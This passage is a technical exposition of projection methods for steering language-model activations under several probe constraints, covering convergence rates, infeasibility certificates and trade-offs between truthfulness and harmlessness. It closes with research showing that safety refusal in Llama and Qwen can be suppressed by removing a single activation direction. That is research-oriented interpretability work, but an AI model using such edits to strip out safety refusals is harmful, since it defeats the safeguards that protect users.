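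The angles between pairs of boundaries are not enough to predict how fast the error falls. If all three cosines were +0.49, every pair of boundaries would meet at the same Friedrichs angle as before. Yet if the engineer required scores of exactly 1, the error would fall by about two thirds per round instead of 4%. Badea and colleagues cite an earlier example of the same kind and define a number for any collection of subspaces. The number is below 1 exactly when convergence is linear, and it gives an estimate of the speed. *Ritt operators and convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2015) reports that mathematicians had no exact formula for the error in terms of that number for more than two subspaces.

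### Hoffman's bound

Half-spaces are not subspaces, and with many probes the set of constraints that need an edit can change from one round to the next. A different theorem covers them. Hoffman (1952), in *On Approximate Solutions of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, proved that a point that almost satisfies a consistent set of linear inequalities is close to a point that satisfies them all. For probe directions of length one, the bound is

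distance to the feasible region ≤ H · √(s₁² + … + sₖ²)

where a constraint that already holds counts as a shortfall of zero. The number H depends on the probe directions but not on the thresholds or the activation.

*New characterizations of Hoffman constants for systems of linear constraints* (Peña, Vera and Zuluaga, 2019) gives a formula for the smallest valid H. The formula is simplest when one direction raises every score. In that case, 1/H is the length of the shortest vector λ₁w₁ + … + λₖwₖ whose strengths λᵢ are nonnegative and have squares that add up to 1. For two probes with a negative cosine c, the shortest vector has equal strengths, and H = 1/√(1 + c). If both shortfalls are 1, the right side of Hoffman's bound is √2/√(1 + c), which equals the size of the smallest edit.

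Peña and colleagues also interpret 1/H as the smallest change in the weights that would let the constraints contradict each other for some thresholds. At c = −0.99, 1/H is 0.1. Moving each probe direction by about 0.07 would make the two exactly opposite, and retraining a probe on a different sample could plausibly move it that far. A long edit is therefore also a sign that the constraints are nearly incompatible.

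Borwein, Li and Yao (2013), in *Analysis of the convergence rate for the cyclic projection algorithm*, show how a bound of this kind leads to linear convergence:

1. A projection of length s reduces the squared distance to the feasible region by at least s².
2. If the activation is far from the feasible region, Hoffman's bound implies that at least one shortfall is large.
3. The round visits that constraint. Either the shortfall is still large by then, which makes for a long projection, or earlier projections in the round have moved the activation far enough to reduce it.
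4. Every round therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the distance.

Alternating projections onto half-spaces thus always converge linearly if the feasible region is not empty. However, this argument gives only a very loose bound on the speed. For k probes, it guarantees that each round multiplies the distance by at most √(1 − 1/(k³H²)). With two probes and c = −0.6, this bound is 0.975, whereas the actual factor after the first round is 0.36.

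The same reasoning works if one constraint is an equation, for instance one that keeps a probe's score fixed while the others are raised. *Basis pursuit by inconsistent alternating projections* (2025) uses Hoffman's result to prove linear convergence for a polytope and an affine set.

### Curved regions

For curved regions, the speed of convergence depends on how large a ball fits inside the overlap. Suppose the feasible region contains a ball of radius r around a point z, and the activation is at distance R from z. If the activation is within ε of every region, then moving it a fraction ε/(r + ε) of the way toward z brings it inside all of them. The distance to the feasible region is therefore at most (R/r)ε, a bound like Hoffman's with R/r in place of H. Linear convergence follows by the same four steps.

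Borwein and colleagues state a slightly weaker condition, which requires only that one region reach into the interior of the others' overlap. The result goes back to *The method of projections for finding the common point of convex sets* by Gurin, Polyak and Raik (1967). Works in English usually spell Gurin as "Gubin".

The guarantee fails when the regions only touch. Suppose an engineer wants to keep activations within a ball of radius 1 around their average, and the ball touches the boundary of a probe's half-space at a single point. That point is the whole feasible region. Put it at the origin, and let the activation start on the boundary at distance t. Projecting onto the ball and then back onto the half-space gives a new distance of

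t/√(1 + t²)

so that 1/t² increases by exactly 1 per round. Starting from t = 1, the distance after k rounds is 1/√(k + 1). A hundredfold reduction takes 9,999 rounds, and a further tenfold reduction takes about a million.

The constraint scores make the activation look closer to the feasible point than it is. At distance t from that point, the activation lies outside the ball by only about t²/2. After about 120 rounds, this violation has fallen a hundredfold, to 0.004, but the activation is still 0.09 from the feasible point. The ratio of distance to violation grows without limit as t approaches zero, so no constant H covers this case.

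Ochiai, Sekiguchi and Waki (2021), in *Exact Convergence Rates of Alternating Projections for Nontransversal Intersections*, prove exact rates for a convex region that touches a line. The flatter the region is at the point of contact, the slower the convergence. If its boundary rises like t², as a ball's does, the distance falls like k^(−1/2), and if it rises like t⁴, the distance falls only like k^(−1/6). Worst-case guarantees are much weaker. For regions defined by quadratic inequalities in the plane, Borwein and colleagues prove a bound with exponent −1/6, compared with −1/2 for the ball. With thousands of dimensions, their exponent is practically zero, and they call the estimate "quite poor" for large problems.

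Exact contact is unlikely, but convergence is also slow for near-contact, which is more likely. If the ball reaches 0.01 past the boundary, convergence is linear, but each round eventually removes only 2% of the error, as with two probes whose cosine is −0.99.

### How Dykstra's algorithm can stall

Dykstra's algorithm can run for many rounds without visible progress. In the case described in the last section, it ended 32 rounds at the same infeasible point. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues, 2020) proves that these stalls can be arbitrarily long.

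Existing formulas for a line and a square make it easy to construct a bad case. One constraint keeps both coordinates of the activation between −1 and 1, which gives the square. The other requires the activation to lie on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. If the activation starts on the line at (−101, 51.5), the nearest feasible point is (0, 1).

The first projection onto the square moves the activation to (−1, 1), and the algorithm records an edit of 100 units to the right. The projection onto the line then moves the activation to (−0.8, 1.4), which is 0.2 units inside the left edge of the square, so the algorithm subtracts 0.2 from the recorded 100 and moves the activation back to (−1, 1). This repeats every round until the recorded edit reaches zero. The activation ends 501 rounds in a row at (−1, 1) before it starts to approach (0, 1).

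Alternating projections, which store no corrections, reach the same limit here without stalling. From (−1, 1), they need 21 more rounds to get within 0.01 of (0, 1). Dykstra's algorithm is delayed here by the same corrections that let it find the nearest point in every case.

During a stall, each recorded strength changes by the same amount in every round, so a program can calculate when the stall will end. *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* (Vestini and Kempf, 2025) derives the stall's length for half-spaces. Each falling strength is divided by its decrease per round and rounded up, and the smallest result is the number of rounds to skip. In the example, this is 100/0.2 = 500. In the paper's test on the same square and line, with a nearer start at (−4, 1.4), the ordinary algorithm stalled until round 16. The modified version detected the stall in round 2 and skipped 14 rounds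 with one update.

Conflict alone never causes Dykstra's algorithm to stall. Unless at least two probe directions partly agree, the algorithm makes the same moves as alternating projections, and each move that changes the activation brings it closer to the feasible region. For half-spaces, the algorithm eventually converges linearly, once it has identified which constraints matter. Vestini and Kempf note that the full error bound includes a constant that nobody can compute in advance, because it depends on when this happens.

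### Stopping after a few rounds

A steering program that runs at every token may have to stop after a fixed number of rounds. If the probes conflict, the constraint visited last then holds exactly, but the other can score lower than it would without steering. In the example with c = −0.6, A's score is 0.04 after one round, because the step for B undoes nearly all of the edit for A. When c is below about −0.62, A's score after one round is below its starting value of 0. Getting back above 0 takes four rounds at c = −0.9 and 35 rounds at c = −0.99. Visiting B first would lower B's score instead, so the order effectively ranks the behaviors, even if the engineer didn't intend it to.

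Averaged projections treat both probes alike but converge more slowly than alternating projections in this example. After one round, both scores are 0.2, and each further round leaves 80% of the shortfall, so a hundredfold reduction takes 21 rounds instead of five. *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* (2023) derives the general relation for a start in either subspace. If alternating projections multiply the error by λ per round, averaged projections multiply it by ½ + ½√λ, which is 0.8 for the λ = 0.36 in this example. From other starting points, averaged projections can be faster if the Friedrichs angle is less than 60 degrees. In the last section's example, where the probes' cosine was +0.6, each round of averaged projections left 20% of the remaining error.

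Stopping alternating projections early is safe in one respect, because no projection moves the activation farther from any feasible point, even when it lowers one of the scores. Dykstra's algorithm lacks this property, and Vestini and Kempf warn that after a fixed number of steps its output may be no closer to the right answer than the starting point was.

Solving for the strengths directly avoids these problems but does not shorten the edit. Shrinking all the shortfalls by the same factor shortens the edit by that factor, so at c = −0.99, lowering the thresholds enough to halve both shortfalls would cut the edit from 14.1 units to 7.1. If that is still too far to move an activation, the engineer has to lower the thresholds further, replace a probe or give up a constraint.

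## What happens when no activation meets every constraint

Constraints from a few linear probes almost never conflict on their own. The feasible region is usually empty because the engineer has also limited how far an edit may move the activation, and probes that partly oppose each other can require very long edits. The algorithms from the earlier sections still produce an activation in this case. Unless the engineer has decided which behavior to sacrifice, the choice of algorithm determines it.

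### When half-spaces fail to overlap

If the k probe directions are linearly independent, the half-spaces overlap whatever the thresholds are. The Gram matrix G then has an inverse, so we can set the strengths to λ = G⁻¹s, where s lists the shortfalls. The edit Σ λᵢwᵢ raises the score of probe j by the j-th entry of Gλ, which is sⱼ, so every score equals its threshold after the edit. Some of these strengths may be negative, and a shorter edit may also meet every constraint.

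In 4,096 dimensions, up to 4,096 random probe directions are linearly independent with probability 1, so their constraints are compatible. Larger sets can be compatible too. Wendel's 1962 theorem implies an even chance that some single edit raises the scores of 8,192 random probes at once, and scaling that edit up far enough satisfies any thresholds.

Constraints can contradict each other only if their directions are linearly dependent and oppose each other. The simplest case is a pair of opposite probes. If A requires a score of at least 1, and B has weights −w_A and the same threshold, then B requires A's score to be at most −1, so no activation satisfies both. Opposite probes can still be compatible with other thresholds. If B's threshold were −2, it would only require A's score to be at most 2, and the activations satisfying both constraints would form a slab where A's score is between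 1 and 2.

Three probes can conflict even if every pair is compatible. In the last section's example, the three directions have pairwise cosines of −0.5, so they lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The three scores of any activation add up to zero, so they can't all reach 1.

### A limit on the size of the edit

A long edit can move an activation away from the region of typical activations, so engineers have good reason to limit its length. A limit of r adds another convex constraint, which requires the edited activation to lie in a ball of radius r around the original. The problem then has a solution only if the smallest edit that satisfies the probe constraints is no longer than r.

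Suppose the truthfulness and harmlessness probes have a cosine of −0.9, both scores fall short by 1, and edits are limited to 3 units. By the formula in the last section, the smallest edit that satisfies both probes is √(2/0.1) = 4.47 units long. The two half-spaces overlap, but no edit within the limit reaches the overlap.

One compromise is to follow the shortest edit that meets both constraints but stop at 3 units. Each score then rises by 3/4.47, or 67%, of what its probe requires. Alternatively, the engineer can meet the harmlessness constraint in full by moving one unit along its direction, which lowers the truthfulness score by 0.9. The 3-unit limit leaves room for a further √(3² − 1²) = 2.83 units at right angles to that direction. These raise truthfulness by 2.83 × √(1 − 0.81) = 1.23, for a net gain of 0.33.

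| Choice | Length of edit | Harmlessness requirement met | Truthfulness requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Smallest edit for harmlessness | 1 | 100% | −90% |
| Harmlessness first, then truthfulness | 3 | 100% | 33% |
| Equal compromise | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Both in full (over the limit) | 4.47 | 100% | 100% |

The two options that use the full allowance raise the scores by almost the same total, 1.33 and 1.34. The behaviors trade off nearly one for one in this range, so there is little geometric reason to prefer either option.

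Limiting the length of an edit also makes some constraints irrelevant. An edit of length r can lower the score of a probe with weights w by at most r‖w‖, so a program can ignore any probe whose score clears its threshold by at least that much. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) uses the same test to discard constraints when training an agent in small steps.

### Proving that the constraints conflict

Farkas' lemma gives a short proof of infeasibility whenever one is needed. For half-spaces it states that no activation satisfies every constraint exactly when there are numbers λᵢ, none of them negative, with

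Σ λᵢwᵢ = 0 and Σ λᵢbᵢ > 0

Such numbers rule out a solution. If we multiply each constraint wᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ by its λᵢ and add the results, the left side is zero for every x and the right side is positive, so no x can meet every constraint. The harder half of the lemma is that such numbers always exist when the half-spaces have no common point.

The numbers λᵢ form a certificate, which anyone can check by computing one sum, without repeating the search that found it. For the three directions 120 degrees apart, with thresholds of 1, the certificate is (1, 1, 1), and the sum gives 0 ≥ 3, which is false. The constraints with λᵢ > 0 can't all be met together, so loosening only those with λᵢ = 0 won't remove the conflict.

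A similar certificate applies when the edit's length is limited to r. If some single edit within that limit could repair every probe's shortfall sᵢ, then Σ λᵢsᵢ ≤ r‖Σ λᵢwᵢ‖, because the right side is the most that such an edit can raise the combined score. In the example with a cosine of −0.9, setting both λᵢ to 1 makes the left side 2 and the right side 3 × 0.447 = 1.34, so no edit of 3 units or less satisfies both probes.

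When there are only a few probes, a program can test every active set. If no set passes all the conditions, then no activation meets every constraint. Detecting this takes more care with methods that repeat projections.

### What the algorithms do with an empty intersection

#### Two regions

Cheney and Goldstein studied alternating projections between two closed convex sets that don't meet in *Proximity maps for convex sets* (1959). In a finite-dimensional space, the projections converge to a closest pair of points, one in each set, if such a pair exists. A closest pair always exists for two polytopes. The vector from one point to the other is called the gap vector.

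In the limited-edit example, one set is the ball of radius 3 and the other is the region where both probe constraints are met. The closest points of the two sets lie along the shortest edit that meets both constraints, at 3 and 4.47 units from the original activation, so the gap is 1.47 units. The point in the ball is the equal compromise.

The gap vector also measures how much we would have to loosen the constraints to satisfy them all. *The Douglas-Rachford Algorithm for Convex and Nonconvex Feasibility Problems* (2019) explains that shifting one set by the gap vector makes an infeasible problem feasible. For the exactly opposite probes A and B, the gap is 2 units, so shifting B's half-space by that much lowers its threshold from 1 to −1.

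When regions are curved, there may be no closest pair of points between them. A curved boundary can keep approaching a flat one without ever touching it, and the projections then move the activation farther and farther from where it started. Limiting the size of the edit prevents this by keeping the activation within a ball around its original value.

#### Three or more regions

With three or more regions, alternating projections generally settle into a cycle. Gubin (also spelled Gurin), Polyak and Raik proved this in 1967 for the case where at least one region is bounded. The three probes 120 degrees apart show what a cycle looks like. Starting from scores of zero, the activation approaches a loop of three points:

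| Just visited | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A program that stops at the end of a round satisfies C but leaves A at −1, below its score without steering. Visiting the probes in a different order changes which score ends up below its unsteered value. The squared shortfalls add up to 5 at every point of the loop, compared with 3 for no edit.

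One might hope that the cycle is at least the best answer to some other question, as the nearest pair is for two sets. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011), in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, proved that it isn't. No function of the points, chosen once for all convex regions, has the cycles as its minimizers. Their argument runs as follows for three regions:

1. Suppose there were such a function Φ(y₁, y₂, y₃). Let region 1 contain only the origin and region 2 only a point z. If the method projects onto region 3 straight from region 1, then y₃ is always the point of region 3 nearest the origin.
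2. Because this holds for every possible region 3, the value of Φ(0, z, y₃) can depend only on how far y₃ is from the origin, apart from a negligible set of distances. It must therefore be the same for y₃ = ρz and y₃ = −ρz, for almost any ρ. The same goes for Φ(0, −z, y₃).
3. Now let region 2 be the whole segment from −z to z. If region 3 contains only ρz, with ρ above 1, the cycle passes through z, so Φ must be lower at z than at −z. If region 3 contains only −ρz, the cycle passes through −z, and Φ must be lower there. By step 2, the values are the same in both cases, so this is impossible.

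Shortening the steps can make the cycle less arbitrary. If each step goes only a tenth of the way to the full projection, the scores of 1, −1 and 0 in the loop above shrink to about 0.05, −0.05 and 0. According to Censor and Zaknoon's *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018), De Pierro conjectured in 2001 that such cycles always approach a least-squares compromise as the steps shrink. Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson later showed that this does not hold in general, using a counterexample with three bounded convex sets in three dimensions.

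#### Averaged projections

Averaged projections reach a least-squares compromise without a cycle. When a minimum exists, they converge to an activation that minimizes

d(x, C₁)² + … + d(x, Cₖ)²

where d(x, Cᵢ) is the distance from x to region i. The copying device from Section 2 explains why. It turns averaged projections into alternating projections between just two sets, so Cheney and Goldstein's result applies. The nearest pair in the larger space consists of one activation, repeated k times, and the k nearest points in the separate regions.

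For the three probes 120 degrees apart, the three edits cancel and the activation stays where it is, with every score at 0. Censor and Zaknoon also describe Combettes's weighted version, in which giving a constraint a larger weight pulls the result toward the region that satisfies it.

*Graph splitting algorithms for inconsistent feasibility problems* (Campoy, López-Pastor and Torregrosa-Belén, 2026) studies a wider family of methods that keep a separate copy of the point for each region and pass information between the copies along the edges of a graph. The change from one iteration to the next approaches a fixed vector, which the paper derives from a least-squares measure of disagreement between the regions. This vector is zero if the regions overlap, so a change whose length levels off above zero is a sign of infeasibility.

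#### Dykstra's corrections

The corrections in Dykstra's algorithm can settle only at the nearest feasible point, by the argument from Noferini and Poloni in Section 2. If no activation meets every constraint, no such point exists, so the corrections never settle.

Bauschke and Borwein (1994) proved in *Dykstra's alternating projection algorithm for two sets* that if the two sets have a nearest pair, the activations still converge to such a pair. If there are several, they converge to the one nearest to the starting point. Meanwhile, the two corrections grow without limit in opposite directions, each by about one gap vector per round. The strengths after three rounds with the exactly opposite probes A and B are as follows.

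| Round | Strength for A | Strength for B | Activation's score on A after visiting A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 1, −1 |

An engineer who looked only at the activation would see a stable pattern. The conflict shows in the strengths, which both rise by 2 per round. The pair (2, 2) is a Farkas certificate because 2w_A + 2w_B = 0, while the thresholds add up to 4.

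The same test works for any number of half-spaces. If a round returns the activation to its starting point, raises some strengths and lowers none, the increases form a certificate of infeasibility. The test also distinguishes infeasibility from the stalls in the last section, where the activation also ends each round where it started but some strength falls every time.

### Deciding what to give up

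Each remedy below gives the program a definite answer, but it also includes a judgment about the behaviors' relative importance that can't be derived from the mathematics.

#### Slack variables with weights

A slack variable tᵢ lets constraint i fall short by some amount, at a price:

minimize ½‖e‖² + ½ρ(a₁t₁² + … + aₖtₖ²) subject to wᵢ·(x + e) ≥ bᵢ − tᵢ

The weights aᵢ set how much each behavior matters relative to the others, and ρ sets how much they all matter relative to the size of the edit. The KKT conditions give tᵢ = λᵢ/(ρaᵢ), so the strengths come from the same small problem as before, with 1/(ρaᵢ) added to the i-th diagonal entry of the Gram matrix. A unique solution always exists, even for exactly opposite probes. With a cosine of −0.9 between the probes, equal weights and ρ of about 20, the solution reproduces the 67% compromise without an explicit limit.

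The weights on the shortfalls set how much a shortfall on one probe counts relative to a shortfall on another, since probe scores have no natural common unit. Doubling a probe's weight vector and threshold leaves its half-space unchanged but doubles its shortfalls, so the probe counts for more.

The form of the penalty matters as much as the weights. With the same limit of 3 units, if the program minimizes the weighted sum of squared shortfalls, doubling the weight on harmlessness moves the result from 67% each to 78% for harmlessness and 56% for truthfulness. A tenfold weight gives 94% and 40%. If the program penalizes the unsquared shortfalls instead, a harmlessness weight only 6% larger than the truthfulness weight is enough to satisfy harmlessness completely and leave truthfulness at 33%.

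#### Strict priority

Strict priority divides the constraints into hard ones, which the activation must satisfy, and soft ones, whose violation the program then minimizes. Censor and Zaknoon credit Combettes and Bondon (1999) with algorithms for this in signal processing. With several ranks, the program minimizes the violation at each rank in order of priority, without increasing the violation at any higher rank.

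Strict priority reflects a judgment that no gain in truthfulness, however large, can justify any loss of harmlessness. This has little downside in the example with a limit of 3. With a limit of 1, however, steering for harmlessness uses the whole allowance, and truthfulness ends 0.9 below its unsteered score. An equal compromise would raise both scores by 0.22. Strict priority also fails if the hard constraints conflict with each other.

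#### Looser thresholds

Lowering both thresholds by 0.33 makes the example feasible and produces the same 67% compromise, but the lower thresholds now apply to every token. An activation that falls short by only 0.2 on both probes could reach the original thresholds with an edit of 0.89 units, but the program no longer requires that edit. The program would also record every constraint as satisfied, so the logs would not show the compromise.

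Censor and Zaknoon describe the same remedy for linear equations that contradict each other because of measurement or modeling errors. They replace each equation with a slab to allow for the error. The same reasoning justifies loosening a probe's threshold by the known uncertainty in its scores, but not loosening it until a solution appears. One experiment described later avoids the problem by constructing a region that can't be empty.

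#### Abstaining or refusing

The program can also leave the activation unchanged, or stop the answer and return a refusal. Leaving it unchanged assumes that the unsteered model is an acceptable fallback, although in the example that model meets neither requirement. Refusing whenever an answer would be only partly compliant is hard to reconcile with a helpfulness constraint, and it can lead to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. An empty feasible region shows only that the probes, thresholds and edit limit are incompatible for this activation, and is not evidence that the user asked for something dangerous.

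### Ordered objectives in training

Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, work out a method for ordered objectives that they call priority-constrained descent. It concerns the training of neural networks, not the steering of activations, but the geometry is the same. Training computes a gradient for each objective, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. One objective is primary, such as accuracy, and the others are secondary, such as having few nonzero weights. With gradients g₁, …, g_K, rescaled to similar lengths, the method chooses the update d that solves

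minimize ½‖d − g₁‖² subject to gⱼ·d ≥ τ‖gⱼ‖² for j = 2, …, K

This is the quadratic program from Section 2, with the primary gradient in place of the activation and the secondary gradients in place of the probes. The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each secondary objective must improve.

Despite its name, the program guarantees progress only on the secondary objectives. For two gradients of length one with cosine c, progress on the primary objective is 1 + τc − c². At c = −0.9, the update makes the primary objective worse once τ exceeds 0.21. The primary objective therefore takes priority only if τ is small enough.

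Varam and AlHajri use Farkas' lemma to show that, for τ above zero, the constraints are infeasible exactly when some weighted average of the nonzero secondary gradients is zero. In that case, their method drops all the secondary constraints for that step and follows the primary gradient. A steering program with the same fallback would make no edit whenever its probes conflicted, even if it could have satisfied most of them.

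In a test with random gradients and up to seven secondary objectives, all 1,785 cases were feasible. This was almost certain in advance, because when there are this few random directions in a high-dimensional space, they are linearly independent with probability 1.

The main experiments removed weights from image classifiers. After priority-constrained descent removed 90% of its parameters, a ResNet-34 network had 70.9% accuracy on the CIFAR-100 image set, compared with 73.3% before pruning and 44.4% with the best of six general multi-objective methods. The advantage was smaller against tuned methods, including ones designed for pruning. At high compression, priority-constrained descent did better in 28 of 47 comparisons and worse in one, with no clear difference in the other 18. Varam and AlHajri attribute the collapse of the general methods to a secondary gradient 10 to 100 times as large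 as the primary one, not to conflict between the two. The pruning results therefore support rescaling the gradients more than any way of resolving conflicts.

When an agent violates some of its constraints, Lim and Yoo's method looks for a step that reduces the violations without breaking the constraints the agent already satisfies. A steering program could use this rule as a milder form of priority that protects whichever behaviors are already acceptable. In their experiments, the method recovered from starting points that violated the constraints. But they assume that some policy satisfies every constraint, so the experiments don't cover constraints that contradict each other.

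## What measurements show about the shape of behavior regions

Projecting an activation into a half-space produces the wanted behavior only if the behavior fills that half-space, or at least the part where the activation lands. Measurements so far partly support this assumption. In several networks, the activations for a category such as a spoken digit or a type of blood cell form a nearly convex region. But a language model's activations for weekdays and ages lie along curves, and one kind of refusal resists control through five directions at once. None of these measurements covers truthfulness or helpfulness.

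### Convex concepts

The idea that concepts are convex comes from cognitive science. Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that people arrange things in a mental space, with similar things close together, and that natural concepts fill convex regions of it. If two shades both count as red, for example, so does every shade between them.

One argument for convexity assumes that people classify each new thing by its most similar prototype. The points nearer to one prototype than to another form a half-space, so the points nearest to a given prototype form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. This argument requires straight-line distance and fails for city-block distance, which adds up the differences in each coordinate. With prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 1), the points (0.9, 0.5) and (0.4, 2.5) are both nearer to the first in city-block distance, but their midpoint (0.65, 1.5) is nearer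 to the second. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, examines arguments from prototypes, cognitive economy, perception and communication, and concludes that none of them makes convexity necessary.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested the idea on neural networks. They scored each class at each layer in two ways:

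- For **Euclidean convexity**, they took two inputs that the network assigns to the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the segment between their activations. They then ran the rest of the network from each point. The score is the share of points that end up in the same class.
- For **graph convexity**, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbors and found the shortest path along the links between two activations of one class. The score is the share of activations along the way that belong to the class.

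Graph convexity allows for curvature, so a ring-shaped class can score 100% on it and still score poorly on Euclidean convexity. A class made of two separate clusters can do the reverse.

The study covered five kinds of data. The table gives the graph score after the labels were randomly shuffled, to show what a meaningless class would score.

| Data | Network | Classes | Graph score with random labels |
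|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Wrist movements | ResNet | 4 | 25% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% |

The real classes scored well above these levels in every case. For blood cells, graph convexity leveled off at 78.4% in a network that had not been trained on the cell types, and at 98.9% after further training on them. For wrist movements, Euclidean convexity rose from about 80% in the first layer to 100% in the last.

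The 100% figure follows mathematically from the last step of these networks, which computes one linear score per class and picks the highest. Class A outscores class B on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where A scores highest is an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. The same holds for a language model's final layer, where the activations that make a given token the most likely one form a polytope. Convexity is not guaranteed at earlier layers. It is also not guaranteed for a behavior such as truthfulness, because many different tokens can begin a truthful answer. The region for truthfulness is therefore a union of many smaller regions, and a union of convex sets need not be convex.

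Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, thinks convexity may indicate how well a network will learn a task (Jensen, *Peeking inside AI brains*, 2025). The evidence for this is weak. Tětková and colleagues found correlations of only 0.22 and 0.24 between a class's convexity before further training and the network's accuracy on that class afterwards. In the supplement to the journal version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), a linear fit between graph convexity and accuracy explains 27% of the variation in accuracy across all five kinds of data, but 7% among photographs and less than 1% among spoken digits. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) also found a correlation between convexity and agreement with human behavior in image models.

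The Euclidean score's main limitation for steering is that it tests segments between two activations already in the class. A projection starts outside the region and stops at its boundary. That endpoint may not lie between any two known examples, so even a perfect score would not show what the model does there.

### What an accurate probe shows

A probe's high accuracy on its own training data means little when activations have thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 4,097 activations under any labeling, even a random one, if they are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). High accuracy on new examples is evidence that a flat boundary separates the activations that occur with the behavior from those that occur without it, but it doesn't show that every point in the half-space produces the behavior.

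Suppose that in two dimensions all activations with the behavior lie within 0.5 of (2, 0), and all those without it lie within 0.5 of (−2, 0). A probe that separates them by whether the first coordinate is at least −1, 0 or 1 is perfectly accurate with any of these thresholds. Projecting (−2, 0) onto the region above each threshold moves it to (−1, 0), (0, 0) or (1, 0), all of which are at least 0.5 away from every example of the behavior. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show which threshold, if any, is high enough for steering.

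A threshold of 2 would move that activation into the middle of the right cluster. But it would move an activation at (−2, 3) to (2, 3), which is 3 units from the cluster's center. The half-space also contains (2, 1000). A probe doesn't capture how far activations normally extend along its boundary, so a separate constraint has to set that limit.

The probe may also detect a property along a direction that has little effect on the text the model generates. Later experiments test for this by editing activations and generating text from them. Some also compare flat and curved boundaries in safety steering.

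### Curved paths through activation space

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against straight-line geometry. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer. The averages for weekdays and months form loops in calendar order, while those for letters and ages form open curves.

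Wurgaft and colleagues drew a smooth curve through each set of averages. They moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and recorded the model's output probabilities at each step. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve to the unsteered model's output probabilities and added up the steered outputs' distances from it along the path.

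| Task | Departure from natural outputs, curved path | Departure, straight path | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

On average, straight paths departed from natural outputs 2.8 times as much as paths along the curve. The last two columns compare the distance between two answers' activations with the distance between their outputs. Distance along the curve matches output distance much better than straight-line distance does, especially for ages.

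Probability passed smoothly from each day to the next on the curved path, but jumped between days that are not neighbors on the straight path. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words together received more probability than any single correct type of answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the paths they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for straight lines.

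These results suggest that a broad region such as "the answer is a weekday" is not convex, since a straight line between two weekday activations can pass through points where the model no longer favors any weekday. They don't show whether the region for a single answer, such as Thursday, is convex, because every path ran between different answers. Safety behaviors may also have a different shape from days and ages, which have a natural order.

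#### When the convex hull contains the wrong points

An engineer could try to keep activations typical by constraining them to the convex hull of the observed activations. The hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the observed activations, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. If the observed activations form a circle of radius 1, the hull is the whole disk.

Suppose the activation starts at (−1, 0), on the circle, and a probe requires the first coordinate to be at least 0. Projection moves the activation to (0, 0), which satisfies the probe and lies in the hull, so the program makes no further correction. But (0, 0) is farther from its nearest observed activation than any other point in the disk. The nearest points on the circle that satisfy the probe are (0, 1) and (0, −1), both 1.41 units from the start, so a program that required the activation to stay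 on the circle would also need a rule for choosing between them.

Splitting the circle into short arcs and projecting onto the hull of one arc would reduce the problem, because the hull of a short arc stays close to the circle. However, the program would then have to choose an arc before projecting, and convex projection doesn't help with that choice.

### How many directions refusal needs

If a flat boundary separates refusal from compliance, moving activations along one direction should control whether a model refuses. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested this for two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The models refuse harmful requests because of their safety training, and they refuse harmless requests if an instruction tells them to refuse everything.

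For each kind, Wang and colleagues took 200 contrasting pairs of activations and extracted one, two, three or five directions from the differences. They tried to induce refusal by adding the directions, and to suppress it by removing the activation's component along all of them. Removal is also a projection, because it moves the activation to the nearest point whose score along every direction is zero.

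One direction was enough to both induce and suppress safety refusal, and further directions added little. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. These results agree with earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that controls refusal, and by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found several independent ones.

Removing five directions did not cleanly eliminate refusal on instruction, where a model refuses because it was told to. In Llama, refusal largely persisted in all four test settings. In Qwen, removing the directions changed refusal but also made many answers incoherent. The directions for safety refusal had little effect on refusal on instruction, although the two kinds of refusal read much the same. Each test setting had only 50 prompts, and a better method of extracting directions might have a larger effect.

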